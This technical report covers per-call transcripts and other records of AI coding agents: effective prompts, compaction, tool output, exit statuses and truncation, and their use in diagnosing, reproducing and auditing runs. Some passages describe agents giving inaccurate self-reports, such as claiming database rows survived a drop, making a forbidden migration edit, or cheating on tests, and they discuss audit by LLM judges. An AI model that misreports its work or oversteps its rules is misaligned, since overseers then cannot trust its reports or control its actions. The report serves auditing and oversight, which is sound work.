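# Per-call transcripts of AI coding agents and their use in audit, debugging and reproduction

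## How a coding agent works and what records it leaves

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and getting the result before it chooses the next one. Developers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent to fix bugs, add features and analyse data, often without watching the work. At the end the developer has some changed code and a short message about it, but there is a record of the steps in between only if a program saved one.

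A per-call transcript is the most complete of the usual records. It stores the full text of every request to the model, the model's reply, and all output from the tools the agent then ran, including errors. Engineers keep these transcripts to find out why a run failed, to reproduce it, or to check how the agent behaved. The transcripts are large, and Claude Code, for example, writes them only if someone turns on the option.

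### One short run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account published by OpenAI, explains what happens inside a run. It follows a request to Codex CLI, the version of Codex that works in a developer's terminal. The user asks in one sentence for an architecture diagram in the project's README file.

A program called the harness sends that sentence to the model along with other text. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. The Codex harness gathers standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user has left in configuration files, and the name of the current folder. It puts the user's sentence last. OpenAI's server then orders the pieces and adds its own system message.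 The effective prompt is everything the model receives in one such request.

A model call is one request and the reply to it. In Bolin's example, the first reply contains reasoning, which the harness receives as a short summary and an encrypted block, and a tool call. A tool call is one action for the harness to carry out, together with its arguments and, once the harness has run it, its result. The model cannot open a file itself, so it produces text in a fixed format that names a tool and a command. In this case the tool is the shell and the command is `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

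The harness runs the command, which can write text to two streams. By convention, standard output (stdout) carries results and standard error (stderr) carries diagnostics. When the command ends, it also returns a number called its exit status, which is conventionally zero for success. In this case, the README's text arrives on stdout. If the file did not exist, stdout would be empty, an error message would appear on stderr and the exit status would be nonzero. The model receives only the parts of this information that the harness passes on.

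The harness then appends the tool call and its output to the input and calls the model again, so the second prompt begins with an exact copy of the first. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, the model reports that it added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture. This closing message, in which the agent tells the user what it did, is the self-report. The imaginary user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the next request contains the entire conversation so far, with the complaint at the end.

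Every model has a limit on how much input it can take, so the conversation cannot keep growing. Once it passes a set length, the Codex harness replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. From then on, the model receives the summary instead of the original messages, though those may still be on disk.

The loop takes very little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose complete loop is 18 lines of Python. Agents differ much more in what they put into each call than in the loop. Codex keeps adding to one long prompt, while Ark builds a new one before every request from the task description, the project's instruction file, a generated note of which files the agent has read and what it has searched for, and the four most recent steps. By the seventh step, the input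 no longer includes the text of a file the agent read in the second step, only the file's name.

### The records, from thinnest to fullest

The least detailed record of a run is whether the tests passed. The code change gives more detail. On GitHub, an agent usually submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description and space for discussion. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs* that a pull request doesn't show which files the agent read before editing, which commands it ran, whether it ran the tests, or what it did when they failed.

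The self-report adds an explanation, and many developers read nothing further. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as "the primary account of what has changed", but the agent writes it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) separate the agent's stated plan and self-report, which are both narration, from the log of executed tool calls, which the harness writes as the calls happen. In the sessions they studied, the self-report referred to about one action in eleven. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction within the log. An exit status is an observation, while the model's statement that a dependency is missing is an interpretation, and a later reader may confuse them if both are filed under "message".

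A summary log records basic facts about a run, such as its status, duration, cost and a line per step, without full inputs and outputs. Claude Code can export one to a company's monitoring system. According to *Monitoring*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for the product, the standard entry for a model call gives the model's name, the estimated cost, the duration and the number of tokens (the words or word fragments that models read and write). The entry for a tool call gives the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and came out. The log includes the length of the user's request but blanks out the text.

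A session log stores the messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Claude Code and Codex both write one by default, as Zhu, Jacob and colleagues report in *TraceLab*. Claude Code saves its log as a file on the user's own machine. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* says that Claude Code keeps the file for 30 days by default and that the format changes between versions, so a script that reads it today may break after an update.

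A session log and a per-call transcript both contain the conversation, but the log is one running history, while the transcript is a series of inputs, each paired with its reply and the full output of the tool calls that followed. For a Codex run that never reached compaction, someone with the session log, the instructions and the tool list could nearly rebuild the per-call transcript, because each prompt extends the one before. For Ark, they would also need to know the rule that determines what the harness includes in each prompt.

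Some existing tools record per-call transcripts. Ark writes its requests and replies to a plain-text file. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a package for controlled experiments on agents. TRACE logs the system prompt, the complete context before each model call, the request as sent to the provider, and every tool definition and tool call. It also logs changes to files, which is useful because a shell command can alter a file without printing anything. Claude Code has an option to export request and response bodies. The inline form truncates each body at 60 KB by default and redacts the model's extended thinking. Another setting writes untruncated bodies to disk.

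| Record | Outcome | Code change | Agent's final message | Time and cost | Tool calls with output | Full input of each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail result | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Code change | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Self-report | as the agent tells it | as the agent tells it | yes | no | no | no |
| Summary log | run status | no | no | yes | names and sizes | no |
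| Session log | if someone adds it | edits made by tool call | yes | usually | yes | in part |
| Per-call transcript | if someone adds it | edits made by tool call | yes | usually | yes | yes |

The outcome column doesn't quite fit the fuller records. In a benchmark, a separate grader decides after the loop ends whether the agent succeeded, so even a complete transcript of the loop doesn't include the verdict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends storing the grader's input, rubric and decision with the agent's submission.

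### How much of this material exists

Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform, covering 40,565 public repositories between May 2025 and September 2026. GitHub shows these logs to anyone who visits the repository, so developers did not have to volunteer them, and the collection includes failed sessions as well as successful ones. The logs total 75.6 million entries and 63 gigabytes, and contain 28.5 million tool calls, about 46 per session that has a log.

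An entry in AgentLogs is a user message, a tool result or a chunk of the model's reply, with its reasoning text, tool calls and token counts. No entry type records the assembled request, so the collection is a very large set of session logs rather than per-call transcripts. A log often contains the instruction file or comment thread behind its session, but not in a field where a researcher could reliably find it. For 25.3% of sessions, nobody can tell which model ran. Almost all the runs are Copilot's, so the collection is a poor basis for comparing agents.

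TraceLab is far smaller and comes from developers' own machines. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 people, with 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. To protect privacy, they removed the text of user messages, tool inputs and tool outputs before release but kept character counts, token counts and timestamps. The released session logs are therefore close to summary logs. A researcher can see how long a command ran and how many characters it printed, but can't tell whether the output was an error message.

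"Session" also means different things in the two collections. In TraceLab it is a whole conversation, with nine requests on average. In AgentLogs it is one execution of the agent, which is closer to a single TraceLab request. An AgentLogs session averages 46 tool calls and a TraceLab request averages 10.8, probably because cloud agents get bigger jobs and fewer quick questions. The number of tool calls varies widely. The median TraceLab request needs two, while one session in a hundred makes more than 1,400.

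Few people keep every input because doing so takes so much storage. In TraceLab's data, the median model call reads about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, takes in 875 new ones and produces 214. A session log stores each new item once, while the plainest form of per-call transcript stores the whole history again at every call. Across the collection, that comes to 54.9 billion input tokens for 187 million output tokens. At roughly four characters per token, Claude Code's default limit of 60 KB would preserve about an eighth of a typical prompt.

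Compaction occurs in 9.7% of TraceLab sessions (18.4% with Codex and 4.5% with Claude Code), mostly in the middle of the agent's work rather than when the user sends a message. The sessions with compaction are the long ones, where someone is most likely to want to know what the model's context contained.

### Three claims about complete records

The first claim is that people need a complete record to find out why a run failed. Failure attribution means identifying the step and the component that caused the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one component invents a fact and a later component that is supposed to check it doesn't, the decisive step is the missed check. The paper argues that reliable attribution requires the inputs to each step as well as the outputs.

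Reproduction can mean two different activities. A re-run starts the same task again with live model and tool calls. A replay runs the harness again but feeds it recorded model replies and tool results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use "replay" for what this report calls a re-run. They also explain that a re-run may go differently because a model draws its tokens at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. A replay requires recorded replies, but the starting conditions might be enough for a re-run. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) rejects the demand for full transcripts in research, calling it "both unmanageable and mistaken" to document every prompt of a session that lasts hours. It argues that the files a project maintains are the proper record of how a result came about, and that the conversation is mostly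 dead ends.

The third claim is about conduct, such as whether the agent cheated on a test or did something nobody had allowed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* makes this claim in its title. When there are millions of log entries, the reader is often an LLM judge, a language model that reads transcripts and labels what happened in them. These judges make mistakes too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked two model-run steps of their study by hand, and one of the steps failed the check.

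It is easier to defend the claim that a complete record is useful for diagnosing an agent's failures than the claim that it is necessary. Valente claims only that tracing facilitates debugging, auditing and failure analysis. If a developer can diagnose even one failure from the code change alone, then not every diagnosis needs a complete record. An experiment that strips fields from a record and finds that accuracy drops is good evidence that those fields are useful, but it does not establish that they are needed, because some of the answers will still be right. More text is not always more useful, either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that logging every streamed fragment buries the agent's decisions under thousands of events.

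A transcript that includes every call may still be insufficient for diagnosis. It can lack the state of the files, the model's encrypted reasoning or the part of the prompt that the provider's server added, and any of these might contain the cause of the problem. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests sufficiency for diagnosis directly by giving a model different views of the same run, with a known answer, so that only the evidence varies.

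## The effective prompt: what the model was actually sent

The effective prompt is the full input for one model call. A developer may type ten words to ask a coding agent to fix a bug, but the effective prompt also contains thousands of other words, most of which the developer has never read.

The effective prompt usually opens with the system prompt, where the harness's maker sets out how the agent should work, and with tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Instruction files hold a team's rules. In Claude Code the main one is CLAUDE.md, which is loaded at the start of every session. Anthropic recommends using it for build commands, conventions and project layout. Memory files hold notes from earlier sessions. The conversation so far follows, either word for word or as compacted. The harness also inserts text during the session, such as a rule that applies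 only to certain files.

A transcript also needs the settings sent with the text, because identical text can get a different answer at medium effort than at high. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and the effort level controls how much work the model puts into a reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the tokens included when sampling from the model, which excludes these settings.

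People often save only the user's request, a prompt template or a configuration file and treat it as the prompt. The user's request is only one part of the prompt. A prompt template is text with blanks that a program fills in to produce a prompt. A configuration file names the model, the tools and the instruction files, and may set the length at which compaction starts. With all of these, an engineer can work out nearly everything the model received on the first call. Every later call also depends on what the tools printed and what the harness did with that output.

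### Call 3 and call 40

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to add a phone number to a shop's customer records. The project's main instruction file gives the command that runs the tests. A separate rule covers only the folder of database migrations, the scripts that change the database's structure. Under that rule, the agent must never edit an old migration and must always add a new one. The harness follows the compaction rules that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, and it compacts the conversation after call 34. Nobody changes the configuration during the run.

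| Part of the effective prompt | Call 3 | Call 40 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | in full | in full |
| Main instruction file | in full | in full, reloaded after compaction |
| Rule about old migrations | in full, loaded when the agent opened a migration in call 2 | absent |
| User's request | word for word | as the summary paraphrases it |
| Conversation | two tool calls with their complete output | a summary of calls 1 to 34, then five calls in full |
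| Files | the old migration, as read in call 2 | two recently edited files, and the bare path of a long third one |
| Effort | high | high |

In call 40, the tests are failing because a column is missing, and the model replies with an edit to the old migration. The configuration has a rule against such edits, but the effective prompt shows that the model didn't have that rule during the call. Someone who checked only the configuration might conclude that the model ignored it. Rules tied to particular files enter the conversation when the agent reads or edits a matching file, so compaction removes them when it summarizes the conversation. The rule will return when the agent next touches a migration, which here is when it makes the forbidden edit.

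The two diagnoses call for different fixes. Rewording the rule would do nothing here, but moving it into the main instruction file would send it to the model on every call. Anthropic advises this for rules that must survive compaction.

After compaction, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the files the agent has worked with, starting with the most recently modified, but it includes only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. It also restores skills, which are saved instructions for particular jobs, but cuts off the end of long ones and drops the oldest when they exceed a total budget. To predict what the model was sent after compaction, an engineer would need the right version of the documentation, the modification time of every file, and the summary, which nobody can predict because a model wrote it.

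### Who writes the summary

The summary comes from a model call with its own prompt. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives the default prompt, which tells the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A developer can supply other instructions, which replace the default entirely. Whether a rule like the one about migrations survives may therefore depend on a prompt the user has never seen. A per-call transcript should include the summarizing call, since it's the only place where the lost text and its replacement appear together.

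Where the summarizing happens also matters. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes setups where the developer's program requests the summary or writes its own, and one where Anthropic's server compacts the conversation once the input passes a set length. When the server does it, the harness can keep adding to its full history, and the server drops everything before the summary. A logged request may then contain a hundred messages that the model did not receive.

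OpenAI's server also compacts conversations, but it stores the compacted state in an encrypted string that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In a sample that OpenAI publishes, the user's message about a landing page for a dog petting cafe stays in plain text alongside the string. When the server compacts automatically, the string can also contain the definitions of tools that a developer added partway through the conversation, so a reader who has only the later requests can't tell which of those tools the model was able to call. Changes to the effort level are recorded in a separate, readable item.

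### Where to record it

An engineer can copy the prompt at several points on its way to the model, and the copies will differ.

One place to record the prompt is inside the harness. Hagar built TRACE on Pi, an open-source harness with hooks, which are points in the loop where outside code can run. Pi has hooks before the agent begins a turn, before each model call, and after the request is converted to the provider's format but before it is sent. TRACE saves the prompt before and after that conversion, which helps locate faults. If an instruction is in the assembled context but not in the serialized request, something went wrong in the conversion.

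TRACE also turns off Pi's default search of the machine for instruction files, skills and extensions, so that a researcher's own setup can't affect an experiment. It records whatever each session did load, and logs how the harness selected each memory, turned it into text, inserted it and modified it.

In Hagar's first experiment with TRACE, inserting one sentence into the prompt changed which sources a model cited first. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with ten fixed search results for each question. In all conditions but one, the harness added a short memory about the user as a hidden message just before the question. When the memory named a right-leaning publisher that the user liked to read, GPT-6 Luna placed that publisher among its first three citations in 58% of answers, up from 8% with no memory. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable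 effect, so the change came from the memory's content, not its mere presence. A log of the visible conversation would contain the same question and ten articles with or without the publisher memory, and nothing to explain the difference. These were not coding tasks, but Claude Code also loads memory before the user types anything.

A hook captures the request as it stands when the hook runs, so the copy is wrong if another extension edits the request afterwards. A closed product may not have a hook in the right place.

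A proxy gets around that. It sits between the harness and the provider and passes the traffic along, so it can copy what was sent without the harness's help. It also records the calls of subagents, which are helper agents that Claude Code starts with their own context windows. The main conversation receives only a subagent's summary and a few details about the run, so a record of the main agent's calls alone would omit the files the summary is based on.

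However, a proxy's copy of one request may omit most of the prompt. OpenAI lets a harness send only the new items, such as a tool result, with the ID of the previous response, and the server supplies the rest. The proxy's record of call 40 might then be a few lines long, even though OpenAI charges for the earlier turns as input every time. An engineer can rebuild the prompt by following the IDs back through the saved requests, provided the proxy was running from the start. The IDs alone can't reliably replace the saved text, because OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default and a developer can turn storage off.

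Some proxies also alter the requests they pass on. LiteLLM, a proxy for models from several companies, can summarize a long conversation before forwarding it, using a separate model that the operator chooses, as LiteLLM's *Claude Code* explains. An engineer who logs requests as they arrive at such a proxy will save the full conversation, while the provider's model receives the shortened version. To record what that model was sent, the engineer has to log requests as they leave the proxy.

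The harness's own session file is the easiest record to get because it already exists, but it may lack the system prompt and the settings. It can also still contain messages that compaction has since removed from the model's input. McCanna, a user who opened Claude Code's session files to read the model's reasoning, found a signature about 600 characters long but no reasoning text.

The provider also holds a copy of the request's input. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) had two OpenAI models turn written theories into small programs. For every call, the study sent the request, fetched the completed response, and then fetched the provider's own record of the input items. A mismatch between that record and the local copy would reveal a fault in transmission or logging. Panossian's calls were single requests with no earlier conversation, but a coding agent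 might make hundreds of calls, and this check would add an exchange to each one. The items a provider stores on receipt also may not include everything its server adds later.

### What a hash proves

Some systems save space by keeping only a hash of each prompt. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can recover the text from the string.

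Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hashes to check their records in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, a study of how language models revise their answers to exam questions after a message from another model. Each prompt came from a template with blanks for the question, the model's earlier reasoning and answer, and the incoming message. The stored records contained a hash of each prompt. The researchers later filled in recovered templates and hashed the results, and for the prompts they audited, these hashes matched the stored ones. The match is strong evidence that the templates and their contents were correct to the last character.

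The match shows nothing about the rest of the run. Li and colleagues had not archived the exact source code for every run, so no single version of the code accounts for all of them. Their study also includes input that a hash of the text would miss. In two of the conditions, the software passed the first model's message by inserting a block of numbers from its internal states directly into the second model. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so its hash would be too, although the second model received different information.

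The method worked because the researchers still had the templates and everything that went into the blanks. Without the templates, they could have used the hashes to confirm a correct guess, but not to recover any of the text. Rebuilding a coding agent's prompt is much harder. For call 40, an engineer would need the summary, every file as it stood when the agent read it, and the exact output of every command, including any dates and temporary file names. If one character is wrong, the hashes won't match, and the engineer can't tell from them where the error is.

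Hashing each part separately would distinguish a mismatch in the tool definitions from one in the conversation. A better scheme is to save each distinct piece of text once, under its hash, and have every call list the hashes of its parts. That keeps the full text without storing the same system prompt hundreds of times. Neither scheme stops someone from replacing a text and its hash together, a problem that hash chains address.

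### What happens after the request leaves

So far the effective prompt has meant both what the harness sent and what the model received. Providers can make these two different things.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results on the server, oldest first, and leaves a placeholder for each. In one sample configuration, clearing starts when the input passes 30,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and removes at least 5,000 tokens at a time. The harness still keeps and sends its complete history. A log of call 40 could therefore contain the whole of a file that the agent read in call 2, even though the model received only the placeholder. A reader might then blame the model for overlooking line 80 of that file. Here the record contains more than the model had, the reverse of the migration example. The request includes the clearing rule, so a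 careful reader can work out what the server removed, but only if the log kept the settings along with the messages.

Some of these rules aren't in the request. By default, Claude Opus 4.5 and later models receive all earlier reasoning, while Opus 4.1 and earlier models receive only the last turn's. Changing only the model's name in a request can therefore change the prompt.

Providers add text too, like the system message that OpenAI's server puts into a Codex request. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, the company's counts may include tokens that it adds automatically and doesn't charge for. Comparing the reported count with the length of the saved text therefore can't confirm that a record is exact, but it's an easy way to discover that half a conversation is missing.

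Reasoning is the most awkward case because the model receives it but the customer can't read it. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. The developer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on most recent models. Both come with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back on the next call. The server then decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the prompt. If the readable field came back empty, adding text to it has no effect.

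A transcript can contain every byte the harness sent and still lack a readable version of much of the information the model had. McCanna warns people to learn this before promising anyone an audit trail. The encrypted copies are still worth saving, because nobody can resend the same request without them.

Resending a recorded request may still fail. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the server now checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before a block of reasoning are the same as when the model produced it. The check is meant to stop other companies from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. It applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. If something has changed, the server rejects the request by default. Developers can choose to have the server drop the affected reasoning and continue,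 in which case the response lists what was dropped.

On Fable 5.2 and some other recent models, the server drops any reasoning that came from an unlinked account and answers without it, giving no error message. An outside auditor who resends a company's saved request could therefore get a normal-looking reply to a prompt that differs from the saved one.

Given these cases, the effective prompt is better defined as what the model received. For a commercial model, the closest copy a customer can get is usually the request as it left the harness. A good transcript labels the request as the closest available copy and includes the settings, the encrypted blocks and any notice of dropped material.

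### The name of the model

A request also names a model, but a provider can later point the same name at a newer version, so that two identical requests a month apart go to different systems. TRACE therefore logs both the name in the request and the name that the provider reports in return. When the request uses a general name, the reported name adds little if it is the same, but it may instead identify a specific version, which the configuration file lacks.

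Panossian used dated versions, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, which guards against a new model being served under an old name. The experimenter still has to trust that the provider serves the same thing under the same date. Hagar's framework can also randomize the order of experimental runs, so that a change on the provider's side doesn't fall entirely on one of the conditions being compared. Developers doing ordinary work have no such protection, so they can't easily tell a change in the agent from a run of bad luck.

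### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude's work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product around the model and says that the API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find. Most users stayed on the default, and many found the agent less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

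Anthropic mentions no such announcement for the other two changes. On 26 March it shipped a feature to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, at that moment, but a bug caused every later request in the session to carry an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. The agent kept working with less and less of the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

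The third change was to the system prompt. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that began "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and also capped most final responses at 100 words. The company had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no problems. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

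The changes reached different users at different times, so from outside they looked like a general and erratic decline. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments masked the reasoning bug. That bug took more than a week to find.

A user who compared full copies of the requests from before and after the changes would have seen the new effort level and the new sentence in the system prompt in plain text. The bug would have appeared as the same clearing instruction in request after request, though the missing reasoning was encrypted. A session file with only the messages would have contained none of this.

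But finding a changed line does not show that it did harm. Anthropic's engineers wrote the sentence about length themselves, and their tests still found no problem with it. No single user could have detected a 3% drop from a few dozen transcripts. The records would have given that user a short list of possible causes, but it took experiments to identify the actual one. The list would still have been useful to people who could report only that the agent seemed worse, and Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the problems.

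The harness's version number is worth saving for the same reason, and it takes up almost no space. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101, so anyone reviewing a bad session from that spring can rule out the bug if the session ran on that version or later.

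## Standard output, standard error and exit status: what the tools returned

Most of the text added to the effective prompt during a long run comes from tools. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) analysed 600 published coding-agent runs and found that tool output accounted for 66–74% of the conversation's growth, depending on the harness and model.

A command's output can exist in three versions. The printed output is everything the command wrote to standard output and standard error. The delivered output is the text that the harness put into the model's next input, after any cutting or filtering. The stored output is whatever the log kept. A log field named "output" could contain any of the three.

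A complete record needs both the output a tool printed and the output the harness delivered to the model, with a mark wherever they differ. Suppose a build prints 60,000 characters, with the compiler's error in the middle. The harness delivers the first 5,000 characters and the last 5,000, and the log keeps only the first 2,000. An engineer with that log can't find out why the build failed or what the model saw before it chose its next step. Logging the full printed output would show why the build failed, but not what the model saw. The harness can record both without storing the text twice if it saves the printed output once and notes the positions of its cuts.

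The delivered output can also contain text that no command printed. If the agent changes to a folder outside the project, Claude Code moves it back and adds a line about the reset to the command's result, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. A reader could mistake that line for the command's output unless the log marks it as an addition.

### A failed test run with exit status 0

Some output is discarded before it reaches the harness. For example, an agent might run tests with `./run_tests | tail -n 3`. The vertical bar is a pipe, which passes one command's standard output to the next command, and `tail -n 3` prints only the last three lines. Agents often do this to keep long output out of their context.

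The test runner prints 212 lines. Line 140 reports a failed test, and the runner returns exit status 1. The last three lines are housekeeping. A summary log might contain this:

```
14:02:11  Bash  success=true  duration=41.6s  output=83 bytes
```

The full record of the same call would be:

```
command           ./run_tests | tail -n 3
standard output   Coverage report: coverage/index.html
                  Temporary database removed
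                  Finished in 41.2 s
standard error    (empty)
exit status       0
sent to model     the three lines above, uncut
```

The status is zero because a Bash pipeline returns the status of its last command by default, as GNU's *Pipelines* explains. The last command was `tail`, which printed three lines successfully.

Someone with only the summary line would probably conclude that the tests passed, if they could tell that the call ran tests at all. With the full record, a reader can see the pipe and can see that none of the three lines of output gives a test result. `tail` discarded the other 209 lines and the shell returned only `tail`'s status, so the reader can't tell from this call whether the tests passed or failed. The engineer has to run them again on the same version of the code.

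A shell option called pipefail makes the pipeline return the status of the rightmost command that failed, which here is 1. It doesn't recover line 140. To keep that line, the agent could pass the output through `tee`, which copies it to a file on its way to `tail`. Pipefail can also make a healthy test run return a nonzero status, because `head` stops reading once it has enough lines, and the operating system may then kill the program that is still writing. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, so the agent would have to set the option every time unless the developer puts it in the shell's startup file, whose options Claude Code applies to every command.

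In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied pyflow, a Python framework whose instruction file still gave a test command for a folder that had moved. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs in pyflow over 80 runs. The outdated command found no tests and exited with an error, but every run that used it piped the output through `tail` or `head`, and the shell reported success. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. This never happened when the researchers corrected the command.

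In all 40 Sonnet runs, the first of these calls printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. A reader with the output was therefore better placed than in the invented example to notice the failure despite the success flag. The damage was small because the agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run.

### Truncation

Claude Code truncates the output of failed commands more heavily than that of successful ones. By default, the model receives up to about 30,000 characters from a successful command. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview and the path of a file containing the rest, which it can read or search. For a failed command, the limit is about 10,000 characters. If the output is longer, the model gets an excerpt from the beginning and end, with no file path. When a long build fails, the model therefore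 has no saved file to search for the missing output, and an engineer can read that output later only if someone arranged to keep a copy.

The harness in *Live-SWE-agent*, a 2025 study of an agent that writes its own tools, returns the exit status and any output under 10,000 characters in full. For longer output, it returns the first and last 5,000 characters, the number of characters removed between them, and advice to try a narrower command. A saved copy of that message shows the size and position of the gap, but not the missing text.

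*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness whose summarizer keeps command output of up to 100 characters word for word and reduces anything longer to a line such as "✓ Command executed (312 lines of output)". A reader with only that line can't tell whether one of the 312 lines reported a failed test. The harness can also write long output to a scratch file and give the agent a hint about how to search it. A shorter log can be easier to work with, but the program that shortens it drops details before anyone knows which ones will matter.

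Kumar found markers of truncation in only 518 of 56,164 tool outputs (0.92%), but these came from 367 of the 600 runs. The median output was only 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the harness and model. For most calls, the output the tool printed and the version delivered to the model are probably identical, and keeping both adds almost nothing.

The agent's next action seems to depend on how the harness marks truncated output. When the marker included advice on recovering the missing text, the next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of cases, compared with 44.0% after a bare marker. However, there were only 50 bare markers, the two kinds weren't randomly assigned, and the data don't show whether the agents recovered the missing text. The dataset also excludes runs that hit their turn limit, which might include agents that used up their turns rereading a large log.

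Missing truncation records left an experiment in *Harness or Model?* (2026) inconclusive. The study lowered a harness's output limit from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 tasks, with one run per task for each of two models. An earlier version took the unchanged costs as evidence against truncation as an explanation. But the logs kept only 2,000-character previews of the tool results, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the lower limit had ever cut anything. The sample was also too small. For one model, the results were compatible with anything from a 20% saving to a 53% increase in cost. The study now advises keeping the raw length of each output and a note of each truncation, which take up a few bytes per call and would have shown whether the new limit ever applied.

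### Lost errors, altered commands and unanswered questions

An agent can discard a command's error messages by adding `2>/dev/null`, which redirects standard error to the null device. Any error message is then missing from every version of the output. Haiku did this in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used pyflow's outdated path. A reader can tell that a message may have been discarded if the log includes the exact command. Otherwise, the empty standard-error field looks the same as it would if the command had produced no errors.

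An ordinary pipe carries only standard output. Writing `|&` instead, or adding `2>&1`, merges standard error into standard output so that both go through the pipe. The harness then can't record which lines came from standard error.

Recording the streams separately also makes it harder to match errors to the output around them. If a script prints each file's name before processing it and writes "unreadable file" to standard error when it hits a bad one, a reader who sees the streams in separate fields can't tell which file caused the error. Timestamps help but aren't fully reliable, because many programs buffer standard output when they aren't connected to a terminal but write errors immediately. An error can therefore arrive before the lines that led up to it.

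A command can change before it reaches the shell. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports that 10.0% of the production calls it classed as exposed to this problem ran with different text from what the model wrote. Among 47,828 shell calls, 426 failed with a Bash or Python parse error. In 306 of these, the model's text was valid, but the software that launched the command had damaged it, usually by cutting it short. The agent received each of the 306 as an error in its own text. An engineer with only the model's version and the error message would also blame the model, so the record needs both the command the model wrote and the command that ran.

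Other commands stop to ask a question, such as whether to delete a file, with nobody to answer. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight harnesses and found that seven close a command's input when they run without a terminal. The program then gets no reply and falls back on its default. With closed input, 18 of 156 test commands returned status zero without doing what was requested. For example, `rm -i` leaves the files in place.

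In one run, a migration script dropped a database and exited with status zero, and the agent reported that the rows were still present. Even a perfect copy of the output can't settle a case like this, so someone has to check the database itself.

### Timeouts and background processes

Harnesses handle timeouts differently. In Yang and colleagues' tests, mini-SWE-agent killed a command after 30 seconds, while Codex CLI returned control to the model after 10. By default, Claude Code waits two minutes and then moves the command to the background, where it keeps running. The result includes the time limit and the path of the output file. Claude Code stops some commands instead, including any that run `git`. If a log says only "timed out", the command might have been stopped or might still be running and changing files.

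A timeout isn't always a fault. Yang and colleagues examined 52,953 shell calls from a development team's sessions, and 81 of them hit a time limit. In 27 of those 81, the agent had written a loop to wait for a build or some other job to finish.

The outcome of a background command is not yet known when the harness first replies. Bash returns zero when it starts a pipeline in the background, even if the pipeline later fails. If the harness later collects the final exit status, that status belongs in the record with the time the process ended.

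When a foreground subagent gives its final response, Claude Code stops any background command that the subagent started, so some of these commands never finish. Yang and colleagues observed this with a test program that logged a heartbeat every two seconds. In Claude Code's background mode, the heartbeats ended when the subagent returned, and the harness didn't notify the agent. The program ran to the end when the subagent started it with the shell's own `&` or `nohup` instead.

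The result may also omit why a command ended. On Linux, a Claude Code user can cap the memory available to commands. If the commands exceed the cap, the kernel kills one of them, and the result does not mention the cap. An engineer would have to find the cause in the settings or the system logs.

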